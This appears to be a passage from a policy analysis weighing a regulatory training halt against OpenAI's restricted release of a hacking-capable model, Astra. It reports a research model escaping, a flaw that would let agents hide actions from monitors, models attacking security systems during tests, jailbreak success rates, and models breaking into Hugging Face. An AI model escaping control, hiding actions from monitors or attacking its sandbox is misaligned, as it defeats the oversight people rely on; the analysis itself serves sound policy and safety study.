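If a trigger had imposed a halt in August, officials would have had to write the conditions for ending it while five companies waited. By 1 September OpenAI believed that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so it would presumably have applied to restart at once. The regulator would have had no agreed standard for judging that application. OpenAI did not publish early guidelines for its safety cases until 28 September, and it still called full safety cases an aspiration.

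### The case that a halt would have helped

OpenAI was too optimistic about its own security. It put new requirements in place and restarted its largest run on 28 August, and its research model got out 23 days later. The first 30-day halt would have covered that date. More importantly, an outside team checking the training environment before the restart might have found the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents later found. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said a pilot review earlier in the year had revealed several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

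These failures matter for Astra because restricting its release only protects against misuse by customers, and the model could also cause harm on its own. OpenAI says that a strong hacking model could do so during internal development as well as after release. Its test results are encouraging. It ran tests in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, and training involves far more than 100 tasks.

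The protection against misuse by customers is also imperfect. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.915^20) of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI has other safeguards that monitor for abuse, so the chance of obtaining a dangerous attack is lower. But nobody outside the company set the standard those safeguards had to meet, and nobody required Google to meet the same standard before it released Carbon.

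### The case that restricted release was enough

OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers, so it can withhold a function from most users, monitor those who have it and tighten the rules later. Google took the same approach with Argon and Carbon without being ordered to. If the danger is that outside users will use a model to break into computers, these restrictions address it directly, and stopping all training at five companies would add little protection.

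A halt on releases could also have delayed repairs to software. Google says Argon found a flaw that other frontier models had missed, which exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. Attackers could have found either flaw first. A regulator could let approved defenders keep using the models during a halt, but that would amount to the restricted release the companies chose on their own.

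The September escape is also weaker support for a halt than the dates suggest. A configuration error caused it, and a halt that ended on 28 September without an inspection of the training systems would have left that error in place. OpenAI found and fixed the related flaws by attacking its own systems during a pause of about a week. The same danger had appeared in July, when models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face, so a trigger that required a Critical finding would have been tied to the wrong event.

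Restricted release seems to have been a reasonable response to the risk from customers, but it left the training systems, where the known failures occurred, to OpenAI's own judgement. A narrower order could have required each developer near the threshold to show that its training environment could withstand an attack by outside testers before it continued training. If this had taken a week at each of five companies, they would have lost 35 company-days of training in total, compared with 150 under a 30-day common halt.
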